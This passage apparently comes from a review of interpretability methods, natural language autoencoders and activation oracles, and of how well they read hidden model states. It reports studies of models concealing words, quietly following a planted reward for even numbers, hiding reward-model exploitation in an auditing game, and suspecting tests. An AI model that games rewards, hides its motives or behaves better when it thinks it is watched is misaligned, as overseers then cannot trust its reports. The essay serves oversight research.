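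To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. They took activations from neutral phrases that appeared in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", so that the tokens were identical even though the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 comparisons and never identified the missing fact. The oracle may not have used the activations, or the model may not have detected that anything was missing, which would leave the oracle nothing to report. A test with a separate decoder would help distinguish these explanations.

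In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle to explain why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. The oracle did better when they pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. It detected the shift even though the model's output hardly changed and a reader of the text noticed nothing. So oracles can detect information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved oracle training in four ways and describe the gain in capability as marginal.

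The comparison applies to NLAs too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests of how much the descriptions reveal.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal a model's working when it isn't in the input. They had models answer about 900 school competition problems without writing any steps, and used NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer. If a model works through a problem internally, a good description should show some of the working.

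Gemma 3 27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. These are the shares of descriptions with each feature:

| Feature of the description | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% |
| Singles that answer out from others | 42% | 0% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Resembles a coherent chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

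Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was close to useless. The wrong answers are the most informative, because a verbalizer that recovers the problem from the activation could solve it and invent suitable working, but would seldom reach the model's particular mistake that way. Such invention would produce the pattern in the table. The same pattern would also appear if the models guessed at the problems they got wrong, because there would be no reasoning to find.

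Hu and Greenblatt also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements, without seeing any activations. The best of ten invented descriptions gave as good a reconstruction as the real one. This comparison slightly favors the invented descriptions, because choosing the best one by its reconstruction score uses the activation. A single invented description usually did worse than the real one, so the real ones probably contain some extra information. But a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description reports the model's reasoning.

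The NLAs are also too imprecise for much of this work. In one test, the researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in a problem. For all three models, the average activation over these versions was a better estimate of each version's activation than the NLA's reconstruction, though Gemma's NLA still picked up some of the differences. A verbalizer that cannot track the numbers in a problem is unlikely to describe a calculation with them reliably.

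### Naming a concealed word

The best evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text comes from models that hint at a word but never write it. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used 12 such models, each made by further training one of four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The paper applied the natural language autoencoder (NLA) released for the original model without retraining it.

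The concealed word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. That alone is not conclusive, because a model's replies contain hints about the word, and a verbalizer could work out the word from them. Torrielli and colleagues therefore looked only at positions in the user's message and the fixed markers around it. This text was the same for all three versions of a model and contained none of the three words. The version's own word still appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of these positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

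Text inversion can't explain this result, since identical text led to three different words, so the information must have come from the activations. An odd word that keeps returning in descriptions of an unrelated message would also stand out to someone who doesn't know the secret. The result does not show that the descriptions explain what the model does with the word. "Moon" could appear in a description because the model is concealing it, or because the extra training made the model represent the moon all the time.

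We learn much less from a word's absence. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles trained further on a concept could fail to name it, even though a simple decoder could still find the concept inside them. The oracles failed at turning the concept into a word, and they were usually confident in their wrong answers.

### Steering a model with an edited description

To test whether a description has anything to do with a model's behaviour, researchers can edit it and see whether the model follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot. At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor R and took the difference:

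Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added this difference to the real activation h at that one token:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

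Since the edited description contains "mouse", the push may make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of that line, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random push had less effect.

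The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the model must have combined the altered information with the rest of its task. This is good evidence that the reconstructed difference carries the meaning of the edit, but weaker evidence about what the original activation held, because pushing the activation can also add information that was not there. The set-up was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the experiment did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

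Steering in a random direction is also a fairly easy control to beat. In one of Hu and Greenblatt's problems, the description mentioned a plausible mistake. Removing that mistake from the description and steering Gemma with the difference led it to the right answer, but the corresponding difference from another problem worked 17% of the time. Claude Opus also guessed the mistake from only the problem and the wrong answer. Edits on another topic, or from another prompt, would therefore be a harder control than random directions.

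### Measuring suspicion of a test

Anthropic tests its models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. To find suspicion that Opus 4.6 had not written down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described its activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions.

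Anthropic reports finding awareness of being tested in 16% of responses in a destructive coding test, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In ordinary conversations the rate was below 1%. This low rate matters because the method flags a response if any of its 50 descriptions shows awareness. If it wrongly found awareness in one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses.

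Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they sampled.
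- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed level on all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results show that the measure responds to something about tests, but Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be responding to a belief. An activation that encodes artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. Some of the flagged descriptions, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this objection well, because a model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested.

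The steering experiment partly answers them, because the researchers derived the direction by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with a matched one that did not. Steering away from that direction lowered the measure, so benchmark formatting alone is unlikely to explain the measure. Still, steering that affects the concept of testing does not isolate the model's beliefs about its own situation.

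The NLA did badly on one direct check. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicion in some responses, yet the NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion. The small sample may explain part of the gap, since the measure used only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so the measure can miss suspicion that is plain in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

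### Finding a planted motive

In an auditing game, the researchers already know the model's hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about a fictional study of flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was exploiting them. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind this and other odd habits.

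Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe and found a description that linked the chocolate to known flaws in reward models. The NLA's own training data contained nothing about the fictional study, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the same documents.

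This is a real advantage, measured against agents that could also question the model and read its answers. It is still far from reliable, since the agents failed at least 85% of the time. An NLA for a later layer revealed only particular habits, not the general motive. The motive may also have been unusually easy to put into words, because the model learned it from documents that described it in plain English.

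### Identifying a state or describing it

Šekrst and Geld think that results like these do not address the main problem. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words *identifies* the activation and may be enough for the reconstruction. The claim about softening bad news *characterises* what the activation does. If we replace that claim with one about the model estimating the reader's social class, the score will change only as much as the new words change the reconstruction. A false claim that leads to an equally accurate reconstruction will score as well as a true one.

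In a contrasting experiment, Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had evidence that the model first represented Texas. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. This was the result to expect if the claim about Texas was true, and the prediction would have failed if the claim was false.

The experiments that deleted or flipped single claims in NLA descriptions covered only claims about the input text, so they don't test claims about what a model intends. Šekrst and Geld are therefore right that a good reconstruction doesn't directly support claims of that kind.

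They go too far if they mean that editing a description can only identify a state. The claim that a model expects a reward for even numbers predicts that it will choose odd ones when "reward" is changed to "penalty", and the model did so, whereas a claim about social class makes no such prediction. As they point out, the model may still have responded to the edit as it would to a written instruction, without having anything we should call a belief. Steering can rule out descriptions that predict the wrong behaviour, but it can't distinguish between two that predict the same behaviour.

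Šekrst and Geld propose using this method routinely. A researcher would edit the characterising claim and reconstruct the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim has no support and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check its behaviour. They also want identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, so that readers can see which claims the reconstruction score supports.

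### Corroboration, themes and hypotheses

Anthropic's researchers reply mainly that methods other than the reconstruction score also support their findings. In one case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong result for a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. When the researchers used a separate method to trace how internal features affect the output, they also found that the precomputed answer had outweighed the tool's result.

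This kind of corroboration supports the claim that was checked but gives little reason to trust other claims. A record of successes would justify trusting unchecked claims only if the checked ones were a representative sample, and case studies tend to be the cases that worked out. Hu and Greenblatt's experiment is closer to a representative sample, but its results are poor. Across the full set of problems, only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers came with a description that gave reasonable confidence about the mistake behind it. Their task is hard and their NLAs are smaller than Anthropic's, so the rate for Claude may be much better, but case studies can't establish that rate.

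Anthropic also advises reading descriptions for themes rather than single claims. The concealed words support this. Each model's own word recurred far more often than the others, so the repetition gave information about the model and not just the text. But a verbalizer can repeat a mistake, such as reading an exam format as awareness of being examined. It is more useful to check whether a theme disappears when its supposed cause is absent, as the testing theme largely did in ordinary conversations.

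The most modest defence of the descriptions is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. This has worked at least once. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker before any obvious cue, such as the word "vodka". This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies.

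A source of hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are false, as long as it suggests things people would not otherwise have considered and there is a way to test them. The first condition needs checking. When Opus guessed at Gemma's mistake, for example, the description added nothing to what a careful reader could suggest. The auditing game does check this condition, and the NLA helped there. But when agents could search the documents the model had learned about reward models from, a simple search usually found the motive, and the NLA was almost a distraction.

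Šekrst and Geld raise a problem with the second condition. Researchers can check a language error against training data, but they may have no independent record for a model that hides its aims. Planting motives partly solves this problem, because researchers can then measure how often a method detects a motive they know is there. To measure how often it reports one that isn't there, they would need to run the same auditors on models without a planted motive and count the false accusations.
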